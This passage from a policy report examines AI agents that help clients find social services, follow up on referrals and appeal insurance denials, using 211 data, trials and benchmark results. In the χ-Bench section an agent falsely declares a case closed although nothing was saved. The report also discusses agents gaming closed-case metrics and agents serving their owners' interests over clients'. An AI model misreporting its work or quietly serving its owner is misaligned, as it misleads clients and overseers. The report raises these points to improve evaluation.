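Insurers have a reason to leave unavailable doctors in their directories, since a long list makes a network look bigger. A 211 centre has less to gain from that, so its records may be more accurate. But they may also go out of date sooner, because a food pantry's stock or a fund's balance can change within a day, much faster than most facts about a doctor's office. Similar call studies of 211 listings are hard to find, as are published accounts of how centres verify their records, so nobody can say with much confidence whether 211 records are more accurate than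 insurers' directories.

In the Accountable Health Communities trial, organisations had to update their databases at least every six months, yet navigators told Beil and colleagues that they struggled to track which services could take new clients. Listings can go out of date between updates. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 5% of correct listings go wrong each month. If each listing is checked and corrected every six months, about 14% will be wrong on an average day. Monthly checks would reduce that to about 2.5%, but even they would be nearly useless for a fund that runs out by the tenth of each month.

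### Wrong rules from New York's MyCity chatbot

Chatbots have also given wrong answers about local rules that are published and rarely change. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city regulations. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes tests its reporters ran in 2024 with another newsroom, THE CITY. The chatbot said employers could take a share of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. It also suggested landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

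The city added warnings and improved some answers, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to general city services. Auditors still found problems, described in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When they asked about business rubbish disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail once the auditors put the words in a more usual order. The auditors warned that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English, who are also among those most likely to need a navigator.

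The city's technology office said that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded, and that dividing by the number of questions asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers that it classed as having "room for improvement". Users' ratings can't settle the dispute. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer. Of those, 50 were dissatisfied, but people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating.

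The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had got rid of it. Today's models handle unusual wording much better, so the chatbot's record is a poor guide to how a new one would perform. Testers could have caught the old chatbot's errors about tips and cash before launch with a fixed list of questions and correct answers, but such a list would not help with the electricity fund's balance, which may not be written down anywhere a model can read.

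### Could agents call every provider every day?

An agent can call services to ask, though, and far more often than a person can. Calling every service in Indiana's original 9,987 records once a day, at two minutes a call, would take about 333 hours. A navigator couldn't do that, but software that makes many calls at once could. If the calls worked, agents could have more information about today's openings than any person has.

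A project in Ireland suggests that mass calling can work for a simple question. The national statistics office had stopped tracking the price of a pint of Guinness in 2011, according to Fortune (2026), so the AI entrepreneur Matt Cortland had a voice agent call more than 3,000 pubs to ask. The Guinndex's *AI engineer uses voice agent to call every pub in Ireland* (2026) reports that 2,052 answered and over 1,000 gave a price. Understanding the replies may not be the main obstacle. In *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents*, an AI system correctly identified 98% of answers from phone surveys, though it conducted only 40 surveys, with eight participants.

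Even so, only about a third of the pubs gave a price, a single public fact that anyone behind the bar would know. Whether a fund will help a particular household is a harder question, and the person who knows may be out. Some phones also go unanswered. Thaplawala and Eldekin made 396 automated calls to the scheduling lines of 198 US hospitals and reached a live person at only one in six hospitals. They work for Sully.ai, which sells AI systems to healthcare providers and so stands to benefit from such a result.

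The answer can also depend on who is calling. Spanish speakers fared worse than English speakers in the calls to primary care offices, and Mental Health America cites a study in which middle-class white callers were more likely to be offered a therapy appointment. An agent's calls in fluent English show how an office treats callers who sound like that. The agent could also call in Spanish, but it would still miss much of what happens when a client walks in. Only a handful of the people Rachel called seemed to realise that she was an AI, according to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026), so the project is little guide to how openly staff would talk to an agent that said it was an AI.

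Daily calls from agents would take up providers' time. If ten organisations each ran a calling agent, a pantry with one volunteer would have to answer ten calls a day on top of those from clients. If every agent and navigator in the county shared one record, a single daily call would be enough. Agents would then probably be better than human navigators at tracking simple facts that change quickly, such as whether a pantry is open or a fund has money. Clients who have been to an office seem a better source than the office itself on how it treats people and which documents it actually requires.

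### Measures for this step

The most useful measure is the share of recommended services that confirm by phone, the same day, that they would take the client. Evaluators would take a random sample of an agent's recommendations and, with the client's permission, call each service within hours. *Secret shopper studies* advises callers to present a specific case, because answers about general policy reflect what staff claim to do more than what they actually do. The caller should therefore describe the client's income, bill and paperwork, and ask whether the service would accept the client today.

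Suppose evaluators call 200 recommended services, 150 answer, and 90 of those confirm they can help. The confirmation rate is 45%, with a margin of error of about seven points. Counting only answered calls would raise it to 60%, but a client can't use a service that doesn't answer. Duplicates also matter, because three listings for the same office give a client only one chance of help. O'Reilly describes a 2014 study of dermatologists in which only 26.6% of listings were unique, took the patient's insurance and offered an appointment.

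An agent could raise its confirmation rate by recommending a service only in easy cases, so evaluators should also report the share of all clients who got at least one confirmed option. They should make the same calls about services that a human navigator recommends to similar clients in the same week. If the navigator's rate is also 45%, the county probably has too few services, which a better agent would not fix.

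The second measure is how long ago someone last confirmed each fact behind a recommendation. A single "last updated" date for the whole listing isn't enough, because a worker may have corrected the fund's address yesterday without asking about its money since spring. Evaluators could set a limit for each type of fact, perhaps one day for remaining funds and six months for an address, and report how many recommendations relied on a fact past its limit. Phone numbers need a limit too. The VA Office of Inspector General, which oversees health care for US veterans, has recommended that facilities regularly verify the clinic numbers they list. If an agent stores a date with every fact, it can also tell the client that nobody has checked the fund's balance since Monday, so she knows to call before making the trip.

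## From a referral to help received

A service that had room for a client when she was referred may still not help her. In Missouri, about four in five people who called 211 got through to an agency the helpline had suggested, but little more than a third received any assistance. An AI agent could narrow this gap where it comes from missed calls, missing papers and forgotten appointments, but it can do much less when an agency has run out of money.

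### What happened to 1,235 callers in Missouri

In *Getting Help from 2-1-1*, Boyum, Kreuter and colleagues (2016) followed a random sample of 1,235 callers to find out what became of their referrals. The table shows what callers reported one month later.

| Outcome after one month | Share of callers |
|---|---|
| Remembered receiving a referral | 93% |
| Tried to contact at least one agency | 91% |
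| Reached at least one agency | 82% |
| Received assistance | 36% |

If these are all shares of the same callers, then out of every 100, 18 never reached an agency, including only nine who didn't try, and 46 reached one but got no help.

The callers had much the same problems as the client with the lung scan. According to the Brown School at Washington University's *Study shows gaps in system for addressing social needs*, 51% wanted help with utility bills, 14% with household goods, 13% with rent and 6% with food. Callers got help most often with food (67%) and least often with housing (17%). When a referral led to no help, the most common reason was that the agency lacked funds.

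The study ran from 2010 to 2012, so its exact percentages are old. But other services have found a similar difference between food and housing. United Way for Greater Austin (2017) found it among callers to its 211 line in Texas, and *Getting to the Warm Hand-Off* found it among 349 referrals by home visitors, who support families with young children.

| Source of the referral | All needs | Housing | Food |
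|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri 211 (share of callers helped) | 36% | 17% | 67% |
| Austin 211 (share of callers helped) | 45% | 30% | 77% |
| Home visitors (share of referrals that led to a service) | 21% | 13% | 30% |

The overall Austin figure includes people who got only part of what they needed. The home visitors' figures are lower partly because they count single referrals, while a caller with three referrals has three chances to get help. Other counts of referrals vary widely. Nevada 2-1-1 (2017) found that 486 of the 1,096 referrals its callers had followed up (44%) met the need. In *Improving community participation in clinical and translational research*, community health workers made 2,174 referrals to social services, and participants reported obtaining 386 of those services (17.8%) within 30 days.

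The Missouri callers who received assistance had three times the odds of saying a month later that their problem was resolved (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 4.1). The difference in the share of people is less than threefold. If a hypothetical 30% of callers without assistance had solved their problem, an odds ratio of 3 would mean about 56% of those with assistance had. Some of the difference may come from the problems themselves rather than the assistance, since a caller who needs a bag of groceries is both easier to help and more likely to be all right afterwards.

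The association was weaker among callers with several unmet basic needs. Boyum and colleagues' data don't show why, but one grant may not be enough for such a household. If a fund pays this client's electricity arrears while she is also short of money for rent and food, she may pay for those first and fall behind on her next electricity bill.

### How much would better matching add?

The Missouri figures allow a rough estimate of how many clients would get help if an AI agent chose the services:

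P(help) = match × reached × accepted

The match value is 0.675, the best service score on the HoosierHelp benchmark. The value for reaching an agency is 0.82, the share of callers who did so. The acceptance value is 0.44, the share of those callers who then got assistance (36 divided by 82). The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. Its second row uses 0.854, the score Li and colleagues report for the same model with cooperative simulated clients.

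| Scenario | Match | Reached | Accepted | Clients helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent on HoosierHelp | 0.675 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 24.4% |
| Same agent, cooperative clients only | 0.854 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 30.8% |
| Every client gets through to the agency | 0.675 | 1 | 0.44 | 29.7% |
| Perfect matching | 1 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 36.1% |
| Acceptance rises by half | 0.675 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 36.5% |
| Perfect matching, and acceptance rises by half | 1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 54.1% |

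Getting every match right would help about as much as raising acceptance from 0.44 to 0.66. In this model, an agent with a perfect benchmark score would still leave nearly two-thirds of its clients without help.

This is an illustration, and some of its assumptions are certainly wrong. The Missouri callers had several referrals each, since the profession's standard was for specialists to give at least three where they could, and the study recorded the first three. An agent that names one service per need would probably do worse at the later steps. But the formula also counts every wrong recommendation as useless, although a service marked wrong in HoosierHelp might well help a real client.

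The acceptance rate also includes bad matches, because the Missouri specialists must have sent some callers to agencies that could never have helped them. Multiplying it by the agent's match rate therefore counts bad matches twice. Suppose the specialists were right 80% of the time and their wrong referrals never led to help. Acceptance after a good match would then be 0.55, and an agent with perfect matching would get help for 45% of its clients. The 0.44 figure is correct only if the 36% is a share of all callers. If it is a share of callers who reached an agency, acceptance is 0.36 and the first row falls to 20%.

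### What following up involves

Suppose an agent has found the client a ride scheme and an electricity fund, and has sent the fund her application. The fund needs her disconnection notice by Friday, so somebody has to remind her, and perhaps explain how to photograph it and where to send it. Then the hospital moves her scan by a day, and somebody has to rebook the ride. If the fund turns her down, somebody has to find another and apply before the utility cuts off her power.

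The hardest part of following up on a referral may be noticing when nothing happens. If a fund hasn't replied to a client's application after ten days, the application could be waiting its turn, or it may never have arrived. If the client stops answering, she may have solved the problem, lost her phone or become too ill to reply. A missed deadline shows up in a calendar, but someone has to decide beforehand how long to wait for a reply before checking.

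Regular contact can also bring out needs that a client denied earlier. *Effectiveness, satisfaction and meaningfulness of a 6-step detection and prevention program* describes a programme for frail older people in which the same worker rang them each month for four months and kept notes of what they told her. Some who had refused help asked for it later, because they had come to trust her or because their situation had changed. A single intake conversation, even a good one, would have missed these needs.

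In the home visitors' records, the amount of follow-up is a poor measure of its value. Food and maternal health services took moderate effort, and about 30% of those referrals led to a service. Help with money and material needs took more work for a similar result, 27%. Housing and child care also took a lot of work but had the lowest success rates, 13% and 10%. Workers probably spend the most time on the services that are hardest to get, so comparing effort with results across services could make follow-up look harmful.

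Most 211 callers get little of this. The average call lasts six and a half minutes, according to NJ 211 (2023). In Dane County, Wisconsin, the helpline's protocol is to call back 5% of callers who got a referral, 7 to 14 days after the call, according to United Way 211's *2023 Follow-up and Quality Assurance Survey*. These follow-up calls mainly serve to measure the service. An AI agent could contact every client who agreed to it, as often as her case required, and may add more this way than by searching a directory.

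### Telling people about a benefit, or helping them apply

Two randomised experiments separated the effect of information from the effect of help with an application. In *Take-up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or older who were on Medicaid and probably qualified for SNAP, the federal food benefit, but were not receiving it.

One group received no contact. A second got a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a state office's telephone number. The third got an almost identical letter with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff asked callers about their income and expenses, advised them on documents, and filled in and submitted their applications. They also dealt with the state's follow-up questions. Most people who didn't respond to their letter got a reminder postcard after eight weeks.

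| Result | No contact | Information only | Information and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | About 30% | About 30% |
| Enrolled in SNAP within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Share of applications that succeeded | About 75% | About 75% | About 75% |
| Cost per additional person enrolled | – | About $20 | About $60 |

People responded to both letters at about the same rate, so the difference between 11% and 18% most likely arose after they called. The help increased the number of applications submitted, and the extra applications succeeded about as often as the others. Without the reminder postcard, the information letter had about 20% less effect.

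Letters alone cost less per person enrolled, but enrolment reached only 11% with them. For every 100 people, letters alone cost about $100 and led five more to enrol, while letters with help cost about $720 and led twelve more to enrol. Adding help therefore cost roughly $89 for each of the seven additional enrolments. For comparison, older Pennsylvanians on SNAP received an average of $119 a month, according to the letter. Staff spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with callers who went on to apply, so software that reliably did part of this work might lower the cost considerably.

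Both letters mostly attracted people who needed SNAP less. People who enrolled because of the letters qualified for smaller benefits and had been less ill than people who enrolled without prompting. They were also more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The 70% who never called were worse off on all these measures. An AI agent that waits for clients to contact it could have the same effect, even if it fills in forms well.

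Finkelstein and Notowidigdo discuss an earlier experiment by Bettinger and colleagues (2012), who encouraged low-income high school seniors to apply for financial aid and go to college. Help with the federal aid form raised applications and college attendance. Families who got information about aid but no help with the form did no better than the control group. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a letter alone nearly doubled enrolment, so the effect of information by itself seems to depend on the benefit and on what people already know.

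### A test that lasts for weeks

HoosierHelp ends with the recommendation, so it can't show whether an agent would follow up. χ-Bench's care-management tasks also stop before anyone carries out the agent's plan.

Developers could add a simulated calendar. On day 1, the agent would submit the client's application. On day 4, the fund would request the disconnection notice, due by day 8, and the client would not answer the agent's first message. On day 9, the hospital would reschedule her scan. A program could check whether the agent obtained the notice in time, rescheduled her ride and tried another fund if the first one refused. Because the days are simulated, a developer could run hundreds of these cases overnight.

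Such a test would be good at exposing forgotten clients, missed deadlines and agents that send nine messages in a week. It could also show whether an agent keeps cases separate when thirty clients need something on different days, which would be useful because agents did badly with a queue of 25 on χ-Bench.

The test could not measure how many real clients would get help, because the developers would have to decide how the fund and the client behave. Suppose they give each fund a 44% chance of accepting the client. An agent that tries two funds would then get help for 69% of clients (1 − 0.56²) if the funds decide independently, but only 44% if both depend on the same state grant and run out on the same day.

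The developers would also have to decide how often a simulated client answers a reminder. Records from real services could supply some of these numbers. For example, the chance of success could differ between food and housing, as it did in Missouri. That would make the simulation more realistic, but the rate at which simulated clients receive help would still come from the data the developers put in.

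### How a record can close without any help

In a closed-loop referral, the organisation that refers a client later learns what happened to her. Typically, a clinic sends the referral electronically, the service records whether it has accepted the client, and the outcome goes back into her file. Bolen, Lever and Mundorf (2025), in *The impact of a bidirectional clinic to community social care referral program*, judged this feasible using electronic health records and called for research on how it compares with other models and whether services can sustain it.

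A working loop would let an AI agent know when a referral had failed, but the loop can close long before the client gets any help. United Way of Greater Cleveland's *How clinics and 211 can work together to meet patients’ basic needs* describes a programme in which clinics referred patients directly to 211, which reached 38% of them. The 87% result for needs includes both those that were resolved and those still in progress, so a family on a two-year waiting list for housing could count towards it. The programme found no immediate improvement in patients' health.

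United Way of Greater Kansas City reports that its 211 specialists handled more than 347,000 contacts in 2025 and met 90% of needs. Its *211 Annual Report* (2026) defines an unmet need as one for which no referral was available at the time of the call. If the 90% uses the same definition, it measures how often a specialist had somewhere to send the caller, not how often the caller received help. Even by this definition, rides and help with electricity bills are among the ten most common unmet needs on United Way's list.

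The same organisation also describes a mother who feared losing the electricity her disabled son needed for medical reasons. She had called before and followed up the referrals she was given, but no immediate help was available to prevent the disconnection (United Way of Greater Kansas City, 2025). Under the annual report's definition, her earlier calls would have counted as needs met if they ended with a referral.

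The table shows how entries of this kind could describe the client with the electricity bill. The situations are invented.

| Entry in the record | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Referral given | She has the fund's number, and the fund is out of money |
| Referral accepted | The fund has put her on a waiting list |
| In progress | Nobody has opened her application for two weeks |
| Client did not follow through | She rang four times and got voicemail |
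| Unable to reach client | She could no longer pay for her phone |
| Client satisfied | She liked the specialist, but the utility cuts her off on Thursday |

Caller satisfaction is a particularly weak substitute for evidence that callers received help. In Dane County's automated survey straight after the call, 95.3% of respondents believed the specialist had answered their questions or resolved their initial problem. Staff later phoned a separate sample and got answers from 380 callers. The published percentages imply that about 65% of them had their need met at least in part, and about 41% in full. The two groups differ, so the figures aren't a true before-and-after comparison, but callers can easily be satisfied with a call and still not get the help they need.

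An agent that earns credit for closed cases would have a reason to use whichever entry closes them fastest. On χ-Bench, one agent declared a case closed although the system had saved none of its work. A record should therefore give the date and source of each outcome, and the source for "help received" should be someone other than the agent. The utility can confirm that a payment arrived, and the client can say whether the car came. The record also needs an entry for cases that ended without help, with the reason, so that nobody has to file them under a more favorable outcome.

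### When the service has nothing left

One objection is that follow-up hardly matters, because clients go without help when there is too little of it. Much of the evidence supports this. The Missouri callers got help with food four times as often as with housing, though the same helpline had referred them. United Way Worldwide (2026) reports that 211 referrals for housing have risen by 150% in ten years, and local 211 leaders call housing the biggest gap in what their communities can offer. According to NJ 211, 95% of 211 leaders reported unmet housing needs. In the Accountable Health Communities trial, people offered a navigator resolved their needs about as often as people with only a list.

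If persistence had gotten every Missouri caller through to an agency, and agencies had accepted the additional callers at the same rate, the share who got help would have risen from 36% to 44%. Better applications might have helped some of the callers whom agencies turned away, but not those who applied to an agency with no money left.

Worse, an agent can look successful without increasing the number of people helped. Suppose a fund can pay 100 bills a month and 200 eligible households apply. Half of them use an AI agent that gets their papers in first, and the fund pays 60 of their bills and 40 of the other half's. A trial that randomly assigned households to the agent would find a gain of 20 percentage points, yet the fund would still have paid only 100 bills. If the households best able to use the agent were also the less needy ones, as with the SNAP letters, the agent would have shifted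 money away from needier households.

The objection is much weaker for benefits that go to everyone who qualifies. SNAP has no fixed number of places, so a successful application in Pennsylvania took nothing away from the next applicant. The same holds for services with spare capacity, where an agent that follows up can increase the total help people receive.

The client with the lung scan could be in both situations. Following up on her ride may fill a seat that would otherwise stay empty, while following up on her bill may only move her ahead of another household. To tell the difference, evaluators can track how the agent's own clients fared and also compare the total number of people each service helped before and after the agent was introduced.

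## Acting for the client when an institution says no

An insurer may refuse to pay for a client's scan, or a fund may reject her application, even when all the paperwork arrived on time. Advocacy means trying to get such a decision reversed or relaxed for the client. An advocate might appeal, call a supervisor, ask for an exception to a rule, or find a doctor who will write the letter the insurer asks for. US patients contest few of their insurers' refusals. An AI agent could make contesting them much easier, but the agent may belong to the institution that made the decision.

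### One refused scan, step by step

Suppose the second test for the client with the lung scan is a PET/CT, which can show whether a tumour has spread, and her insurer refuses to pay for it. The table shows what happens from the refusal to an independent review. The details are invented, but Chen and colleagues describe a χ-Bench task about a 67-year-old man with a lung mass, where the paperwork has similar gaps.

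| Stage | The difficulty | What the advocate supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Denial letter | It cites a policy section and a deadline, and she understands neither | A plain explanation, and the question of whether she wants to contest it |
| Missing report | The report on her first scan is in the hospital's files, but nobody sent it | The report |
| Incomplete note | The lung specialist didn't write down how the scan would change her treatment | A call to the specialist's office about what the policy requires |
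| Letter of medical necessity | The specialist has no time to write one | A draft for the specialist to correct and sign, or another doctor who knows the case |
| Doctor-to-doctor call | The insurer offers a time when the specialist is operating | A new time, and a page of notes on the disputed point |
| Appeal to the insurer | The company is reviewing its own decision | A complete file before the deadline |
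| Independent review | She doesn't know that she may be able to get one | The form, and help with filling it in |

An agent could do much of the paperwork well. It could compare the policy with her records in minutes, notice the missing report and draft the letter. It can't sign the letter or take the specialist's place on the call, so it has to get busy people to act, which may mean ringing the same office four times. It also has to recognise when the insurer is right. If a cheaper scan would answer the specialist's question, the client is better off having that scan next week than winning an appeal in two months.

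Other refusals have no formal appeal. A charity fund that helps each household only once a year may make an exception for someone awaiting a cancer diagnosis if a worker who knows the manager asks. An agent that only applies the published rule would mark the client ineligible and close the case.

### How often patients appeal

US insurers often require prior authorisation before they will pay for a service. In 2026, KFF, a health policy research organisation, published three analyses of denials. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private Medicare plans. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* uses figures for 2025 that a new federal rule required insurers to publish. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* looks at bills for care already received by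 patients with plans bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov.

| Denials | Share that patients or doctors appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Private Medicare plans, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Private Medicare plans, largest insurers, 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Private Medicaid plans, largest insurers, 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, largest insurers, 2025 | Not published | 43% |
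| HealthCare.gov plans, bills after treatment, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |

The two Medicare rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that success declined. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and the 2024 figure counts partial reversals.

Many patients don't know whether they can appeal a denial. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. If a private Medicare plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen automatically with private Medicaid plans or HealthCare.gov plans. When HealthCare.gov insurers upheld a denial, patients took it to an outside reviewer only about 4% of the time. An agent that told every refused client about these rights, and filled in the form for those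 who wanted it, would probably increase both awareness and appeals.

### Why the success rate doesn't apply to every denial

Private Medicare plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, and nobody appealed about 3.6 million of these decisions. Appeals would almost certainly have reversed far fewer than 2.9 million of them, which is the estimate if they had succeeded as often as the appeals that were filed.

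Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. They can also send documents that the original request lacked, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, as KFF points out. Success also varies by service. Private Medicare insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. They reversed only 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

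A random sample that includes the other denials is a better guide to them. HHS OIG, the federal health department's inspector general, had experts review 250 denials that 15 large Medicare insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The experts found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of these cases, the insurer had said documents were missing, but the experts found that the patient's existing records were enough (HHS OIG, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*). An advocate with access to the records could have pointed this out.

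These figures allow a rough estimate of how many unappealed denials were for care that Medicare's rules cover. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019. If all of those were among the 13% of denied requests that met the rules, then about 6% of the unappealed requests also met them. If none were, the share is about 14%. Applied to 2024, this would mean between 200,000 and 500,000 such denials. The sample was small and is now old, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also leaves out requests that would have been approved with a missing document, which an advocate could have won as well.

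### Lawyers in eviction court

A randomised trial can show what an advocate adds, which appeal statistics can't do because people with stronger cases may be more likely to get an advocate. In eviction cases in Shelby County, Tennessee, 91% of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 5% of tenants. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports a trial that randomly offered 307 tenants there a free lawyer and compared them with 833 who got no offer. Having a lawyer cut the share of tenants with an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61.0%. It also cut the average amount courts ordered tenants to pay by $1,196, or about half.

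During the first part of the trial, lawyers could help tenants apply to an emergency fund that paid overdue rent, and having a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of getting this money by 23.8 percentage points. After the fund closed in January 2023, the lawyers' effect on judgments shrank to a fall of 8.0 points (standard error 6.9), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 6. The lawyers could still delay quick evictions, but they no longer clearly prevented them. Caspi and Rafkin didn't randomise the date the fund closed, so something else could have changed at the same time, though they looked for other causes and found none.

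An AI agent that drafts a strong legal argument may achieve little for a tenant who can't pay the arrears, unless it also finds her money to pay them. How much help she needs may depend on the court. An agent could offer something closer to limited legal help than to full representation. In a Massachusetts housing court, tenants with full representation kept the right to their homes no more often than tenants with limited help, according to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*.

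Tenants in Memphis valued a lawyer for more than the judgment. In a survey with real stakes after the fund had closed, 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000 in cash, although their average income was about $1,400 a month. Their most common reason was that a lawyer would reduce their stress. No one has shown that an agent's letters would have the same effect.

### Whose interest the agent serves

An insurer, a hospital and a benefits agency could each offer the client an AI agent to help with her case. Each would have reason to score its agent on closing cases correctly under its own rules, which for the insurer includes refusing requests that don't meet its policy. The hospital's agent might argue hard for a scan that the hospital will bill for, but not mention a cheaper one across town. The agency's agent could apply an income limit correctly and never tell her that the office can waive it. None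 of these agents would have to say anything false, and the client might reasonably assume that each was acting in her interest.

Human navigators have employers too, so the conflict isn't new. Insurers also use contractors to make decisions, and these contractors may share the insurer's interests. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, handled half the requests for skilled nursing facilities in the inspector general's 2026 review. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth denials that patients appealed. The American Hospital Association, which reported these figures, represents hospitals that lose income when insurers refuse requests, but the figures come from the inspector general. NaviHealth's patients may have differed from the others, so the comparison doesn't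 prove that ownership caused the higher refusal rate.

χ-Bench has tasks for both sides. Of the 25 in which the agent acts for a clinic, eight require a complete request, twelve require the agent to find missing documents, and five require more medical evidence before the clinic can apply. Chen and colleagues include appeals in their description of the clinic's work, but none of these tasks asks the agent to appeal a denial.

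Ten of the insurer's 25 tasks should end in a denial. Four of the 25 start after the insurer has issued a preliminary denial and the patient's doctor has asked for a call. The agent must then defend or change the denial, and two of the four calls should end in approval. So the benchmark penalises an insurer's agent that refuses everything, but it tests disputes over denials only from the insurer's side.

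Agents passed about 55% of their attempts at these four calls, averaged over all 30 combinations of model and supporting software. They passed 1.6% of attempts at the clinic's tasks with missing documents. Four tasks are too few for a firm comparison. Nine of the clinic's tasks are also among the 17 that no agent ever passed, possibly because the scoring is faulty. Even so, finding the missing report is one of the first things the client with the refused scan needs from an advocate.

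One of the successful calls concerned a 58-year-old man whose doctor wanted a CT scan with a computer-generated view of his upper digestive tract. The insurer's policy classed this use of the scan as unproven. The doctor conceded that nobody had tried an ordinary examination under sedation, and the agent upheld the denial and sent letters explaining how to appeal. That may well have been the right result for the patient, but the agent, unlike an advocate, had no particular reason to check whether sedation would be dangerous for him.

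### One agent files and another reviews

Chen and colleagues also ran 23 of the clinic's cases with one agent acting for the clinic and another for the insurer, each with its own tools and records. Both agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. A case counted as a success only if both agents passed every check. The success rate on these cases was 30.4% when the clinic's agent worked alone and 0% with two agents.

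Part of this fall comes from the scoring, which now requires two agents to succeed instead of one. On its own, GPT-5.5 passed 32.0% of the insurer's tasks. If the two sides succeeded independently at those rates, about 10% of the 23 cases, or two, would pass. Even then, a single run of each case would produce no successes about one time in ten. This check is rough because the insurer's tasks were different cases, but the zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

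In 18 of the failed cases, the insurer's agent never completed the medical director's decision. Two requests never reached the insurer, and Chen and colleagues count five more that failed the final quality judgement. These categories add up to 25, so they must overlap or contain an error. Most patients in the failed cases would have had neither an approval nor a denial to appeal. A human advocate would ring the insurer after a few days and ask what was holding up the decision.

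Five cases needed a call between the patient's doctor and the insurer's doctor, and neither agent requested one in any of them. The agents did hold two calls in cases that didn't need them. Some of the five may have stalled before it was clear that a call would help. In a real clinic, the specialist might never learn that the insurer was willing to talk.

Nobody in this test acted for the patient. Developers could add a third agent to represent her, with access to her records and the right to ask each side for updates. They could then see whether fewer cases stalled.

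### When appeals become cheap

If an agent can write an appeal in a minute, many more people will send one. If agents raised the share of private Medicare denials that patients contest from 11.5% to 50%, appeals would rise from about 470,000 a year to about two million, assuming the same number of denials as in 2024. Large insurers could hire more reviewers or stop refusing requests that they would approve on appeal, but a county benefits office may not be able to do either.

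Schmitz and colleagues call this agentic flooding, when AI agents increase the number or complexity of requests enough to strain a public service. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of their 84 possible cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, reported 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters there ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of success had improved.

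The collection can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Demand for some of the services was rising before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues call the strain moderate so far.

The greater danger for clients may be how offices respond. The quickest way to reduce demand is to make applying harder by charging fees, limiting the number of requests, requiring appointments or closing online forms. Governments had already done something like this in 14 of the 84 cases (17%). Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for requests to see government documents. In many places the law forbids fees for welfare applications, but an office can still require people to come in person.

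Such obstacles deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills more than others. A $30 appeal fee could shut out the client with the electricity bill, while a company that files thousands of claims for a share of the proceeds could easily pay it. A required appointment at the county office would also stop her, because she has no car. She could lose access because other people use agents, even if she never has.

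Offices have alternatives, but most take longer. They could use forms with fixed fields instead of free text, verify identity online so that nobody can file the same claim repeatedly, or prefill information the government already holds. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check now which services are most exposed, because a redesign started after a surge begins is unlikely to be ready in time. In 21 of the study's cases (25%), governments had introduced their own AI tools, mostly to help with a single step such as sorting comments.

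The worry that agents will flood institutions with appeals is a poor reason to stop them from appealing. An insurer or office that relies on people giving up has a low workload partly because those people go without things they are entitled to. But an agent that contests every refusal takes up time that reviewers could spend on someone with a better case, so it needs to distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

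### Measuring an agent's advocacy

An agent's appeal success rate is a bad measure, because the agent can raise it by contesting only the easiest cases. Evaluators need to examine a random sample of all its clients' denials, including those it didn't contest. A panel with no ties to the institution could decide which denials were wrongful, meaning the rules entitle the client to the service once her file is complete. The panel shouldn't know which denials the agent contested.

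The table compares three imaginary agents. Each agent's clients received 200 denials in total, of which the panel finds 50 wrongful and 150 justified. For simplicity, the institution never reverses a justified denial.

| Measure | Contests only sure winners | Contests everything | Contests selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges filed | 10 | 200 | 60 |
| Challenges that succeeded | 100% (10 of 10) | 18% (35 of 200) | 50% (30 of 60) |
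| Wrongful denials reversed | 20% (10 of 50) | 70% (35 of 50) | 60% (30 of 50) |
| Valid challenges attempted | 20% (10 of 50) | 100% (50 of 50) | 80% (40 of 50) |
| Unfounded challenges avoided | 100% (150 of 150) | 0% (0 of 150) | 87% (130 of 150) |

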